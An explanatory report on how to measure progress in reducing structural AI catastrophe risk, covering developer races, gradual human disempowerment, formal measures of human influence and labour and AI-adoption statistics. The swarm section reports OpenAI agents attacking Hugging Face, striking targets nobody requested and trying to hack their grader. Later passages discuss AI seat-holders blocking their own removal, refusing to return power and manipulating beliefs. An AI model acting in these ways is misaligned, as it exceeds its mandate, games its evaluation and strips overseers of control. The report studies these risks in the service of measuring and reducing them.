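# Measuring progress on reducing structural AI catastrophe risk

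## Structural risk and what it means to measure its reduction

Structural risk from artificial intelligence (AI) arises from the incentives and relations among many actors, and it can remain even when each AI system works as intended and nobody means harm. Writers on AI safety usually distinguish it from the more familiar risks of accidents, in which a system behaves in a way nobody wanted, and misuse, in which someone uses a system to cause harm. Work on structural risk includes laws, agreements between companies or states, and research on how large numbers of AI systems behave together. The people who do and fund this work want to know whether it lowers the chance of a catastrophe, but they have no agreed way to find out.

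### Accidents, misuse and structure

The term "structural risk" goes back to Zwetsloot and Dafoe's *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019). They argued that discussions of accidents and misuse focus on the last step before the harm, such as a careless engineer or a malicious user, even though in many situations changing one actor's behaviour would leave the level of risk about the same. They compared this to an avalanche, where it can be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set the snow moving.

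Their historical example is the European railway system of 1914, which worked as its designers intended. On one prominent reading, which historians still dispute, its interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, which helped turn largely defensive decisions into a general war.

AI and its surroundings influence each other. AI could help a state track its rival's missiles and submarines, and the rival, fearing that it could no longer retaliate after a nuclear attack, might escalate first in a crisis, even if no AI system took part in the fighting. Existing pressures also shape how people build AI. When an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian in 2018, investigators found that the car had detected her early enough for the emergency brake to prevent the crash, though commentators had first blamed its vision system. Engineers had switched the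 brake off because they feared that jumpy braking would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and because they wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of closing the unit.

The Uber crash was an accident as well as an example of structural risk, and this overlap matters for measurement. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a post co-written by the AI policy researcher Jess Whittlestone, treats structure as a perspective one can take on any risk. On that view, it is better to ask how much a change in incentives would reduce a particular risk, compared with other interventions. It makes little sense to ask what share of AI risk is structural. Anyone who claims to have reduced structural risk should therefore explain which catastrophe has become less likely, and through which incentive.

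### Races, swarms and gradual disempowerment

The standard example of structural risk is a race between developers. Each company may value safety and still cut its testing short because it expects its rivals to do so. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, lists this risk as "competitive dynamics" and includes competition between states as well as firms. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that the joint result can be unsafe even if every competitor acts rationally, but acknowledges that liability, coordination and the commercial value of reliable products can counteract this pressure.

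Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had pairs of people play a stylised AI race. In each round, a player chose either Safe development, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe development, which moved them a step and a half and paid more immediately. Unsafe choices also raised the player's own chance of a setback if they won or tied, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. The results supported neither of the two predictions the researchers had registered in advance, which were that a higher maximum would make people play more safely and that a person's general appetite for risk would predict their choices.

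In an exploratory analysis of 338 participants, the pair found that people chose Unsafe more often after their rival had done so, and more often when they were behind. The evidence for the effect of position is weaker. After rounds in which both players had chosen Safe, it was statistically significant in one version of the full regression (p = 0.048) but not in another (p = 0.113). The setback in the game also affected only the reckless player, while a mistake by an AI company could hurt everyone. This is thin evidence about companies, but it fits the structural picture because what the rival did predicted behaviour better than attitudes to risk did.

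Harm can also come from AI systems interacting with one another. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) includes cases where several problems combine into a risk greater than their sum. *How are AI agents used?* (March 2026) still rated the structural risks of AI agents, which act through software tools as well as producing text, as mostly theoretical. In July 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Amodei writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that the agents acted as a devoted collective, attacked targets nobody had asked them to, and tried to hack the grader scoring them.

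Dario Amodei is not a neutral witness, because he heads Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic is winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares to the public. The attack is also only partly an example of structural risk, because the agents were not doing what OpenAI intended. The structural part is how the agents behaved as a group, which tests of one agent at a time might never have revealed.

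The third example is slower. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that humans could lose their influence over the economy, culture and states step by step, without a machine revolt. These systems serve people tolerably well today, partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because the systems need human labour and thought. A government that depends on its citizens' taxes has a reason to keep them productive, and soldiers can refuse orders. As AI replaces workers, officials and soldiers, both of these sources of influence weaken. Firms and states that keep humans in charge fall behind those that do not, so the replacement continues even where many people dislike it. AI may also be more ruthless than people in pursuing any harmful goals these institutions already reward. The loss of influence then spreads from one system to the next. Companies that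 grow rich from automation can buy influence over law and opinion, and a state that distributes AI profits to people who no longer pay taxes gains leverage over them. In the end, humans can neither command resources nor affect outcomes, and may be unable to meet even their basic needs.

The argument rests on mechanisms and historical parallels, such as oil-rich states that depend little on their taxpayers, and nobody knows how likely the outcome is. *Gradual disempowerment*, a profile by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, expresses great uncertainty and lists several objections: advanced AI may itself help people avoid the problem, AI systems that are not scheming against humanity may be very unlikely to cause an existential catastrophe (a permanent loss of humanity's potential), and a future in which humans hold less power might not be bad.

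### Why nobody can count the outcome

People usually measure a risk by counting how often the harm occurs. Road-safety engineers can do this because crashes are frequent and there are many roads. But a catastrophe that ends human control of the future would happen at most once, and the years before it would pass without one whether the risk was large or small.

A short calculation gives an idea of how little a safe year reveals. Suppose that the yearly risk is constant and is either 2% or 1%. The chance of getting through a year is then 0.98 or 0.99, and one safe year favours the lower figure by

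0.99 / 0.98 ≈ 1.01 to 1.

Each further safe year multiplies the odds by the same factor, so ten of them favour the lower figure by about 1.11 to 1. Someone who began the decade undecided, with a probability of 50% on each figure, would end it at about 52.5% for the lower one. To reach odds of 10 to 1 takes

ln 10 / ln(0.99 / 0.98) ≈ 227 years.

Even if the lower figure were correct, the world would have only about a one-in-ten chance of surviving that long. Smaller risks take longer to tell apart, and distinguishing 0.2% a year from 0.1% with the same confidence takes about 2,300 years. A catastrophe in any given year would favour the higher figure by only 2 to 1, and might leave nobody alive to make the calculation. These estimates also assume that the risk is constant, whereas a funder with a three-year grant wants to detect a change in it.

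There is also no comparison group for the whole planet. World Bank evaluators define impact evaluation as a counterfactual analysis of how an intervention affected people's final welfare. The counterfactual is what would have happened without the intervention. Nobody can observe it, so evaluators usually estimate it from a comparison group, such as villages that a programme did not reach.

Comparing companies or countries is of limited help in measuring an intervention's effect, because two biases that the World Bank's evaluators warn of, contagion and self-selection, are severe here. Contagion occurs when the intervention also affects the comparison group. If one developer slows down, its rivals may hurry to overtake it or may relax, and in either case the gap between them no longer measures the effect of slowing down. Self-selection occurs when participants differ from non-participants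 to begin with. For example, the companies that sign a safety pledge may be the ones that were already careful.

### Indicators, validity and Goodhart's law

Researchers therefore fall back on indicators, observable quantities that they take as signs of something they cannot observe directly. Kulveit and colleagues propose economic, cultural and political indicators. Other groups publish scorecards that rate AI developers against fixed safety or transparency criteria.

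An indicator is useful only to the extent that it tracks the concept it stands for, a property called construct validity. Counting elections and oversight boards, for example, could fail to detect a decline in human influence over government. Kulveit and colleagues describe a possible future in which both survive, while politicians turn to AI systems for advice on which laws to pass, how to write them and even what the law is.

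Researchers would normally test an indicator against an independent measure of what it is meant to track. Kulveit and colleagues admit that no such reference point exists for many of the systems in question, and they leave open how to measure whether an intervention works. The concept of gradual disempowerment is also still loosely defined. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) calls for a formal framework to define it even within military AI, and warns that it might be too subtle to detect before humans have ceded authority.

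An indicator can also become less useful once people aim at it, a tendency known as Goodhart's law. The number of safety reports that a developer publishes may be a fair sign of care while nobody rewards it. Once investors or regulators do, the developer can publish more reports without taking more care. In this field, the same tendency is also part of the danger. Kulveit and colleagues quote the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who feared that machine learning would make people better at getting "what we can measure", which could lead to a slow catastrophe.

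### From activity to risk: the results chain

Evaluators of development aid handle a distant goal by dividing the path to it into stages. *Impact Evaluations and Development*, guidance from NONIE, a network of evaluation bodies, uses the usual sequence of inputs, activities, outputs, outcomes and impacts. A version better suited to AI governance starts with an activity and its output, such as a paper or a law, followed by changes in conduct, then in exposure to the danger, and finally in risk.

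Embedded evaluators are outside specialists who work within an AI company with much the same access as its employees. They check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, and they report incidents. Amodei's September essay committed Anthropic to admitting them, and *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) includes them among its five principles for legislation. Suppose a policy institute takes up the idea.

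- **Activity.** The institute drafts a bill and argues for it. Anyone can verify that.
- **Output.** The legislature passes the bill. This too is public.
- **Changed conduct.** Developers let the evaluators watch training as well as inspect finished models, and they hold a system back when the evaluators object. A company could also obey the letter of the law and steer its guests away from anything awkward.
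- **Changed exposure.** Fewer dangerous systems go into use. Here Zwetsloot and Dafoe's point about single actors returns: if a rival beyond the law's reach builds what the regulated companies held back, the world is about as exposed as before.
- **Changed risk.** The probability of catastrophe falls, by an amount that nobody can observe.

Amodei's plan reflects the weak link at exposure. In it, one company can embed evaluators alone, but limiting the pace of progress takes coordination, first among companies in democracies and then between states. Companies' promises also go further than their actions. According to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman also pledged to admit evaluators, while the big AI companies kept investing heavily in more capable systems.

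The counterfactual gets harder to establish with every link in the causal chain. *A Note on "Impact" and "Impact Evaluation" in the Public Sector GPS*, from the Evaluation Cooperation Group, a forum of development banks' evaluation offices, explains why. Close to a project's outputs, the situation before the project is a fair stand-in for what would have happened without it, but outside factors matter more further along the chain. A before-and-after comparison might show fairly well that a law brought evaluators into companies, although Anthropic had volunteered to admit them first. It would be harder to show that the evaluators changed the chance of a catastrophe, because new models, new competitors and changes of government can also affect it.

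Drawing the causal chain does not show that each step leads to the next. According to the glossary in the World Bank's *Evaluation of International Development Interventions*, many programme diagrams list activities, outputs and outcomes without explaining how they connect. Even good evidence that a law changed conduct does not show that the change in conduct affected the risk.

### How high, whether falling, and why

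Discussions of progress often conflate three questions: how high the risk is, whether it is falling, and whether a given piece of work reduced it. Answering one does not answer the others. Suppose that the yearly risk rises from 1% to 2% after a law takes effect, but would have reached 3% without the law. The law worked even though the risk doubled. Or suppose that the risk falls from 2% to 1% because technical progress stalls. Governance research done that year did not cause the fall.

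They also require different evidence. An expert's estimate of 2% is evidence about the level of risk, but not about its direction unless someone made a comparable estimate earlier. A statistic that researchers collect the same way every year can be evidence about the trend even if nobody knows how to convert it into a probability. Crediting a law or a grant with the change requires estimating what would have happened without it, a problem evaluators call attribution. The OECD/IsDB's *Glossary of Key Terms in Evaluation and Results-Based Management for Sustainable Development* (2024) has a separate entry for contribution, a more modest concept that fits cases where a law is one of several causes and nobody can work out its share.

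Amodei makes a demanding claim about his own company, writing that Anthropic was founded on the idea that it could reduce the overall risk from AI compared with a world in which it did not exist. His evidence is that recruits who chose Anthropic for a responsible practice tell the companies they turned down why, and those companies then take more interest in the practice. This is an interested party's account of changed conduct, which is two steps removed from a change in risk. He also grants that a leading company speeds up the whole field, which by his own reasoning leaves less time for safety work. Judging whether Anthropic has made the world safer would require weighing these two effects against each other, and Amodei measures neither.

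## Formal measures of human influence over collective decisions

Gradual disempowerment would be easier to track if researchers could quantify human influence. In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) used social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups combine their members' views into one decision, to try to do this for group decisions. Alvin Moon is a mathematician and Benjamin Boudreaux a policy researcher at RAND, a nonprofit research institution. Other researchers have defined the power of a single person or machine. Their work is relevant to whether people can get what they want, which can't be determined by counting votes.

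### Decisive coalitions

A decisive coalition is a set of decision-makers whose agreement is enough to fix a collective outcome. On a committee of five that decides by majority, any three or more members form one, which makes sixteen decisive coalitions. A coalition is minimal if it stops being decisive when any member leaves, so only the ten sets of three are minimal. A coalition can also be decisive for some choices and not for others. If a bank lets software approve small loans but requires an officer's signature on large ones, the software alone is decisive only for the small loans.

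Moon and Boudreaux propose tracking how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and who belongs to them. They describe three pathways by which AI reduces human agency. Human disenfranchisement means fewer people hold decision-making roles. AI enfranchisement means AI systems gain decision-making power and so become members of decisive coalitions. AI agenda control means AI systems shape which options reach the people who decide.

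In the model's formal end state, a single minimal coalition is decisive for every choice. Any group that can decide anything must then include every member of that coalition, so each member has a veto and nobody else's agreement matters. If the coalition has only one member, that member is a dictator, a term *Impossibility in Belief Merging* (2016) uses in a related setting.

This description alone does not distinguish a machine takeover from some ordinary human arrangements. For example, five people who can act only unanimously also have a single minimal coalition, all five of them, that is decisive for everything. The distance from the end state therefore indicates disempowerment only when considered together with who belongs to the coalition.

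### A committee of five

Suppose AI systems take over the seats of the five-member committee one at a time. There are always ten minimal coalitions of three members each, but the mix of humans and AI systems in them changes.

| AI seats | Minimal coalitions of humans only | Mixed minimal coalitions | Minimal coalitions of AI systems only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
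| 3 | 0 | 9 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

When AI systems hold two seats on a five-member committee that decides by majority, every majority includes at least one human, and the three humans can decide without any AI. If a third seat goes to an AI, the AI systems can decide without any human, and the two remaining humans need an AI's vote to decide anything. The mean number of humans in a minimal winning coalition does not show this shift, because it falls by the same 0.6 with every seat that goes to an AI, from 3 with no AI seats to 0 with five.

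Disenfranchisement instead changes the number and size of the minimal coalitions. If the committee abolished seats as software took over the work, going from five humans to three and then to one, the ten minimal coalitions of three members would become three coalitions of two, and then one coalition of one. The coalitions' composition would not reveal this change, because every remaining decision-maker would be human.

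For areas such as democratic governance, military applications and critical infrastructure, Moon and Boudreaux recommend that policymakers consider requiring a minimum number of humans in every decisive coalition. If the minimum were one, this committee could have two AI seats. It could also have three if decisions required four votes. The AI systems could then pass nothing alone, but the two humans would need two AI votes to pass anything, and any two AI systems could block them. This kind of minimum therefore ensures that the humans can block a decision together, but not that they can pass one without AI support.

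### What a count of seats leaves out

Humans could also hold all five seats while three of them approve all of an AI system's recommendations without reading them. All ten minimal coalitions would formally be human, but the system would have as much control as if it held three seats. Experiments, covered in a later section, can test how often people behave like this.

In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), an interview about the model, Boudreaux suggests tracking how often humans override AI recommendations, how long they have to decide, and how broad an AI system's authority is. Override rates are hard to interpret on their own. A 2% rate could come from careful reviewers who catch every mistake of a system that is wrong 2% of the time, or from careless reviewers who catch a fifth of the mistakes of a system that is wrong 10% of the time. An organisation could tell these cases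 apart by planting known mistakes among the recommendations and counting how many the reviewers catch.

Seats can also be less independent than they look. Suppose two of the five seats belong to AI systems and every member votes as if by coin toss. Each AI system will be on the winning side in 11 out of 16 votes, or about 69%. If both seats run the same model and always vote together, they lose only when all three humans oppose them, so they win 7 out of 8 votes, or about 88%. The minimal coalitions are the same in both cases. With three AI seats, the risk that the AI systems will decide alone depends on how often they agree, and copies of one model would probably agree more often than systems from different developers.

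An AI assistant that controls the agenda can influence a collective decision without having a vote. Suppose that five humans must choose between plans A, B and C. Two of them rank the plans A, B, C, two rank them B, C, A, and one ranks them C, A, B. Majorities then prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. If the assistant narrows the three plans to two, it can make any plan win by pairing it with the plan it beats. Circular preferences like these are a special case, but even when one plan would beat both others, the assistant can keep it from winning by leaving it off the list.

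Boudreaux considers agenda control the subtlest of the three pathways, because people never learn about the options that an AI system has excluded. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) says that democracies cannot outsource agenda-setting, the formation of a public will, or the final choice without undermining their worth. A record of votes covers only the last of these functions.

Coalitions can represent agenda control if the analyst counts the assistant as a participant. No plan can pass unless the assistant lists it, so each minimal coalition consists of the assistant and any three humans. But the analyst can make this correction only if they already know who draws up the list.

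Some losses of influence involve no collective decision of this kind. *Human empowerment in an AI society*, a post on the forum LessWrong, defines disempowerment as a loss of causal influence over decisions, infrastructure and the future course of the systems people live in. This definition includes cultural drift away from human origins. Nobody votes on how a language or a fashion develops, so it is unclear whose agreement to count.

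### Power, empowerment and understanding

Theorists of artificial agents have defined power without referring to votes. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, wanted to know whether highly capable AI agents would tend to seek power, which they understood as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. They modelled the world as a set of states, with actions that lead from one state to another with given probabilities. A goal assigns a reward to every state. They then defined a quantity called POWER for each state *s*:

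POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V\*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here V\* is the total reward the best possible strategy would collect from *s*. R(s) is the reward for already being in *s*, which the agent can no longer affect. The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. E is the average over many possible goals, and the first factor keeps the result on a sensible scale.

If the rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, a dead end has a POWER of 1/2, the average of a single draw. A state from which the agent can settle in whichever of two places it prefers has a POWER of 2/3, the average of the larger of two draws. These values depend on which goals the analyst includes in the average. Including only the goal of reaching the dead end would give the dead end the highest POWER, so anyone applying the measure to humans must first choose which human goals to count.

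POWER also assumes that the agent follows the best strategy for each goal. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) extended the power-seeking results to many decision-makers that do not act optimally, but the original definition still fits people poorly. A visitor facing a panel of unlabelled switches would have as much POWER as the engineer who built it, because the calculation assumes that both know which switches to press.

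An older measure, empowerment, leaves goals out. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, describe it as the capacity of the channel from an agent's actions to what it later senses:

Empowerment = max I(A; S)

I(A; S) is the amount of information, in bits, that the later observations S carry about the actions A, and the maximum is over all ways of choosing the actions. If every action has a predictable result, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of results the agent can tell apart, so eight distinguishable results give 3 bits. Empowerment measures the influence an agent could have, whether or not the agent uses it, but excludes influence the agent cannot perceive. Salge and colleagues point out that an agent with a poor model of the world can estimate its own empowerment incorrectly.

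Empowerment measures the effects a person can produce and perceive, even if they are useless to her. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) gives an example in which an AI assistant that blocks all of a human's goals leaves her with more empowerment than one that makes them all attainable. The human has four possible goals and three steps in which to act. The first assistant blocks all four goals but lets her flip seven irrelevant switches. At each step she can flip one switch or none, which gives eight options, so her empowerment over three steps is 3 × log₂ 8 = 9 bits. The second assistant freezes the switches and makes every goal attainable. She can then reach one of four goals at one of three steps, or do nothing, which gives 13 possible histories and about 3.7 bits.

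Their other example is closer to the problem of controls that a person does not understand. A human has two possible goals and reaches whichever she pursues 90% of the time. Someone then swaps the controls, so that pursuing either goal produces what pursuing the other used to produce. Her success rate drops to zero, but an observer of the outcome could still learn 0.9 bits about which goal she was pursuing, the same as before the swap. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues call this information goal revelation. The example assumes that she does not change her behaviour. If she found out about the swap, she could use the other control and succeed as often as before. She has therefore lost her understanding of the controls, and a measure of influence alone would not detect this loss.

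Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, start instead from what people can attain, given a model of how they behave. For each possible goal *g*, they define a capability C(g), the probability that a person would reach the goal if they pursued it, with a discount for delay. As Ruiz-Serra and colleagues present the formula, a person's individual power is

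I = log₂ Σ C(g)^ζ

The sum runs over the possible goals, and an exponent ζ greater than 1 gives more weight to reliability. With ζ = 2, a person who is certain to attain any of four goals has log₂ 4 = 2 bits. Someone who is certain to attain either of two goals but can't attain the other two has 1 bit, and someone with a 50% chance of attaining each of the four has 0 bits. The swapped controls would reduce every capability to zero.

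This handles the problem of understanding better, but it depends on the list of goals and on the accuracy of the model of human behaviour. Heitzig and Potham also intend it mainly as an objective for AI systems to pursue, and optimising for a measure can make it less reliable (Goodhart's law). In their earlier paper, *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), they expected an AI system with such an objective to ask for confirmation before making irreversible changes, but also warned that it might manipulate people's beliefs.

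The choice of measure matters even outside contrived examples. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues simulated 1,000 random environments with 50 states each and no irrelevant switches or swapped controls. Empowerment and goal revelation picked the same best state in 57.8% of the environments. Goal revelation and a score based on individual power agreed in 41.8%. They compare this to a coin flip, which somewhat understates the agreement, since random picks among 50 states would match only 2% of the time. Still, someone choosing between policies would often get a different answer by using a different measure.

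### Whether people could take control back

A transfer of power matters less if people can undo it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* therefore defines humanity as permanently disempowered only when it has lost both its meaningful influence and any realistic means of restoring it. Delegating decisions to AI systems does not meet this definition as long as people keep effective decision rights, replacements for those systems, and institutions that can revise the arrangement.

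Moon and Boudreaux recommend that organisations assess whether they could restore human decision-making if the loss of agency accelerated. In the RAND interview, Boudreaux gives three reasons they might fail: AI systems in control would have to agree to hand power back, people might no longer have the skills to use it, and removing AI from many decision-making structures at once could be very costly and complicated.

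If the five-member committee chooses its own members by majority vote, humans can remove AI systems from it only while humans hold at least three seats. Once AI systems hold three seats, they control ordinary decisions and can also block their own removal, so humans need the consent of at least one AI system to reverse the change. If a parliament appoints the committee instead, people can remove the AI systems even when they hold a majority, as long as people still control the parliament. An assessment of reversibility therefore has to include whoever can change the rules.

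Turner and colleagues prove a result that fits this intuition. If an agent can move between two states in either direction in a single step, without any chance of failure, the POWER of those states differs by at most

(c − b)(1 − γ)

where *b* and *c* are the lowest and highest possible rewards. For rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, the difference is at most 0.01. Giving away a decision costs a patient agent almost nothing if it can take the decision back at once. People may lose their skills in the meantime, however. A realistic model would have to treat a workforce that has forgotten how to do the job as a different state, from which the way back takes longer.

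An organisation could test its capacity to work without an AI system by switching the system off for a week and recording how long staff took to resume the work, how many decisions they completed, and how many mistakes they made. Repeating this drill every year would show whether that capacity was changing. One office's success would be weak evidence about a whole economy, because if every office had to recover at the same time, they would compete for the few people who still knew the work.

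### Data and practical use

A voting body's formal coalitions take the least information to identify of any quantity in RAND's model. An evaluator needs the decision rule, the holder of each seat, and the choices the rule covers. These are often public, but they would stay the same even if AI systems wrote every forecast the members read. To detect that influence, an evaluator would need the drafts, the discarded options, and records of how long members spent on the advice and how often they rejected it.

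POWER and empowerment require a model of what each action can lead to, and POWER also requires a set of goals. Researchers can write down such a model for a small simulated world, but doing so for a government ministry would be far harder. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* faces the same difficulty at a larger scale. It defines the gap between AI's capabilities and society's capacity to control AI as one quantity minus the other, but acknowledges that neither has an agreed scale. The formula helps organise a discussion, but nobody could use it to measure the gap.

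Ruiz-Serra and colleagues offer something closer to a working instrument, a minimum value for goal revelation that an evaluator can calculate from usage logs. It uses the share of sessions in which users achieved the goal they were pursuing, P, and the average number of possible goals that a session satisfied, intended or not, K. With N possible goals, K/N is the success rate one would expect by chance. The minimum is

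P log₂(P / (K/N)) + (1 − P) log₂((1 − P) / (1 − K/N))

Suppose there are ten possible goals and each session satisfies one of them on average. If users get what they want in 80% of sessions, the minimum is about 1.97 bits, out of a possible 3.32. If they succeed in only 50%, the minimum drops to 0.74 bits. At a success rate of zero it is still 0.15 bits, because a system that always avoids what the user wants also reveals something about the user's goal. The evaluator therefore has to check that users succeed more often than chance before treating a positive figure as a good sign.

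The logs must also record what each user was trying to do, and someone must decide which goals to include. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues advise against training a system on this figure, since rewarding a system for its score makes the score unreliable. They tested their measures only in simulations, and the 2025 paper on human power likewise called for assessments with human subjects.

Moon and Boudreaux want researchers to design benchmarks for whether AI systems reduce the number of humans in decisive coalitions, influence outcomes or shape the available options. They also want organisations and governments to track the composition of coalitions over time, and suggest that bodies such as the US National Institute of Standards and Technology could treat this composition as a dimension of AI risk. A benchmark that tests a model in isolation would be of limited use, because the same model might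 have a vote in one organisation and only draft letters in another. Boudreaux said in June 2026 that RAND was still developing what it calls agency audits, which would assess how each new model might affect human decision-making in the settings where people use it. Nobody appears to have used any of these methods to measure a real institution and published the results.

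## Economic, cultural and political statistics as signs of disempowerment

Statisticians have measured pay and output for decades, and some now count the firms that use AI. These statistics were not designed to measure human influence, but they cover whole economies and come out regularly. Kulveit and colleagues list economic, cultural and political indicators of disempowerment but give no values for them. Of the main items on their list, only labour's share of income has a long official data series.

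### Labour's share of income

The labour share is the percentage of output that goes to workers as pay and benefits. It matters here because people influence the economy through their work and by spending what they earn. Kulveit and colleagues say that the US labour share stayed around 60% for over a century and that consumer spending is about 70% of GDP.

The U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) puts the labour share at 53.0% in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947. This series covers nonfarm businesses, which produce about 76% of GDP. A broader measure, pay and benefits divided by gross domestic income, was 49.6% in the same quarter, according to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026). That could make 2026 the only year since 1929 in which workers received less than half of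 US income. Because these definitions give different levels, the gap between 60% and 53% does not show a fall.

Revisions also make the recent trend in the labor share uncertain. The first estimate for the first quarter of 2026 was 54.1%, as reported by Indeed Hiring Lab, the research arm of a jobs website. The U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics later lowered it to 53.7%. The estimate for the second quarter was first 52.9%, as reported by the news site GDN Online, and then 52.8% in the Bureau's *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*. After the national accounts were revised in September, the third quarter's 53.0% was the lowest on record, so the second-quarter figure must have been raised to at least 53.0%. Fortune (2026) gave 53.8% for the third quarter of 2025, so the labor share fell by about 0.8 points over the year, only twice the size of the revision to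 the first quarter of 2026.

AI need not be the cause of the decline. The labour share equals

hourly pay / (output per hour × price of output)

so it falls whenever productivity and prices together grow faster than pay. In the year to the third quarter of 2026, hourly pay rose by 4.5% and output per hour by 2.1%, slightly less than the average since 1947. If AI were replacing workers on a large scale, one would expect faster productivity growth than that. GDN Online attributes the decades-long decline to forces such as weaker unions and globalisation.

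Workers' hourly pay also rose 1.0% from a year earlier, after inflation. This does not rule out disempowerment, because in the milder of Kulveit and colleagues' two economic scenarios, which they call relative disempowerment, people keep getting richer while their share of economic influence shrinks.

### AI's share of output, decisions and spending

Kulveit and colleagues also want statisticians to measure AI's share of GDP as a category separate from labour and capital. No official series measures this. In Stanford HAI's *How Do Governments Track and Understand AI?* (2020), the computer scientist Ray Perrault explained that this is difficult partly because nobody can draw a clear boundary around AI. For example, it makes up a small share of the cost of a self-driving car, and outsiders did not know how much of Google's revenue came from it.

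National accounts also make AI's economic contribution hard to measure. Suppose an insurer replaces clerks who cost $500,000 a year with software that costs $200,000. The fee becomes the software company's revenue, which pays for engineers, computers and shareholders' profits. The accounts record the wages and profits but have no separate entry for what the AI contributed.

The nearest substitute is the Transformation Tracker in Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026), which follows 12 US series that would change if AI drove explosive economic growth. As of May 2026, seven showed no evidence of this transformation, three showed mild evidence and two showed strong evidence. The lab did not find them decisive as a whole. Computing equipment's share of all business equipment counts as mild evidence, but it has only returned to its level of the early 2000s. Capital's share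 of income counts as strong evidence because it keeps rising, but it was already rising long before generative AI, so we can't use the rise to separate AI's effect from older causes.

Nobody appears to publish the share of major corporate decisions that AI makes. In August 2026, Goldman Sachs surveyed 2,473 alumni of its US programme for small businesses. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) reports that 42% of the AI users used it for financial analysis and business planning, up from 18% in 2024. These firms are not a representative sample, and an owner who asks AI for an analysis may still make the decision themselves. About 74% of the AI users had no formal policy on how employees may use it, so many probably could not say which decisions it influences.

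There is also no public data series on spending by AI systems without human supervision. Payment records show who paid whom, but rarely whether a person approved the purchase. Any future figure would depend heavily on how such spending is defined. Automated systems already trade shares and manage logistics without a person approving each transaction, so a broad definition would produce a large total that had little to do with recent AI.

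### Counting the firms that use AI

Official statistics are much better for counting AI users. Every two weeks, the US Census Bureau sends its Business Trends and Outlook Survey to 200,000 of the 1.2 million businesses in its sample. Until November 2025, the Bureau asked whether a business had used AI "in producing goods or services" in the last two weeks. It then broadened the question to use "in any of its business functions".

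*Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a Federal Reserve note, reports that the rate under the old question grew by 3.9 percentage points, or 68%, in the year to September 2025, which implies a level just under 10%. *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, an analysis of the Census data by the consultancy Kent Applied, gives a rate of 17.3% two months later, in the first survey with the new question. The rate stayed between 17% and 20% from December to early May, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). It reached 24.6% by early October 2026.

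The published figure therefore rose about as much when the question changed as it did in the following eleven months. In manufacturing, the new series began 159% above the old one. Poleg warns against reading the jump as growth in adoption alone. Willison's (2026) chart in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"* separates the two series with a gap marked as not comparable.

Surveys taken at about the same time also disagree, partly because they count different things.

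| Survey | What it counts | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau | Firms that use AI | December 2025 | 18% |
| Census Bureau, weighted by employment | Firms that use AI, with larger firms counting for more | November 2025 to January 2026 | 32% |
| Real-Time Population Survey | Workers who use generative AI at work | November 2025 | 41% |
| Survey of Business Uncertainty | Workers whose firm uses large language models | November 2025 | 54% |
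| Survey of Business Uncertainty | Workers whose firm uses any AI | November 2025 | 78% |

About 57% of US firms have fewer than five employees, while the 0.9% with 250 or more employ over half of the workforce. Large firms use AI more, so weighting firms by employment raises the estimate. Allen thinks that differences in sampling and in what each survey counts probably explain most of the variation. But *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper and the source of the 32% figure, suggests that weighting alone accounts for less than a quarter of the gap between 18% and 78%. Some of the rest may come from question wording and from who responds. Executives answer the survey with the highest figures, and they may feel pressure to report that their firms use AI.

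None of these rates distinguishes light from heavy use. In the survey of executives, 35% used AI for an hour a week or less. In the Goldman Sachs sample, 86% of businesses used AI, but only 15% had fully integrated it into their core operations. *Census Data Show AI Spreading Inside Firms Before It Shows in Layoffs*, an article from the AI-assisted news site The Culled Criterion, cites the Census working paper as finding that two-thirds of adopters mainly used AI to augment tasks and that only 2% reported AI-related job cuts.

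### Dashboards

Some groups have tried to gather such series in one place. The website *Tracking AI Influence*, motivated by the gradual disempowerment hypothesis, collects recent news and metrics of AI's influence over important social functions. But AI's influence can grow without people losing any. For example, a doctor who consults a diagnostic system, and overrules it when she has reason to, lets it have some influence over her decisions but may gain more control over her patients' health.

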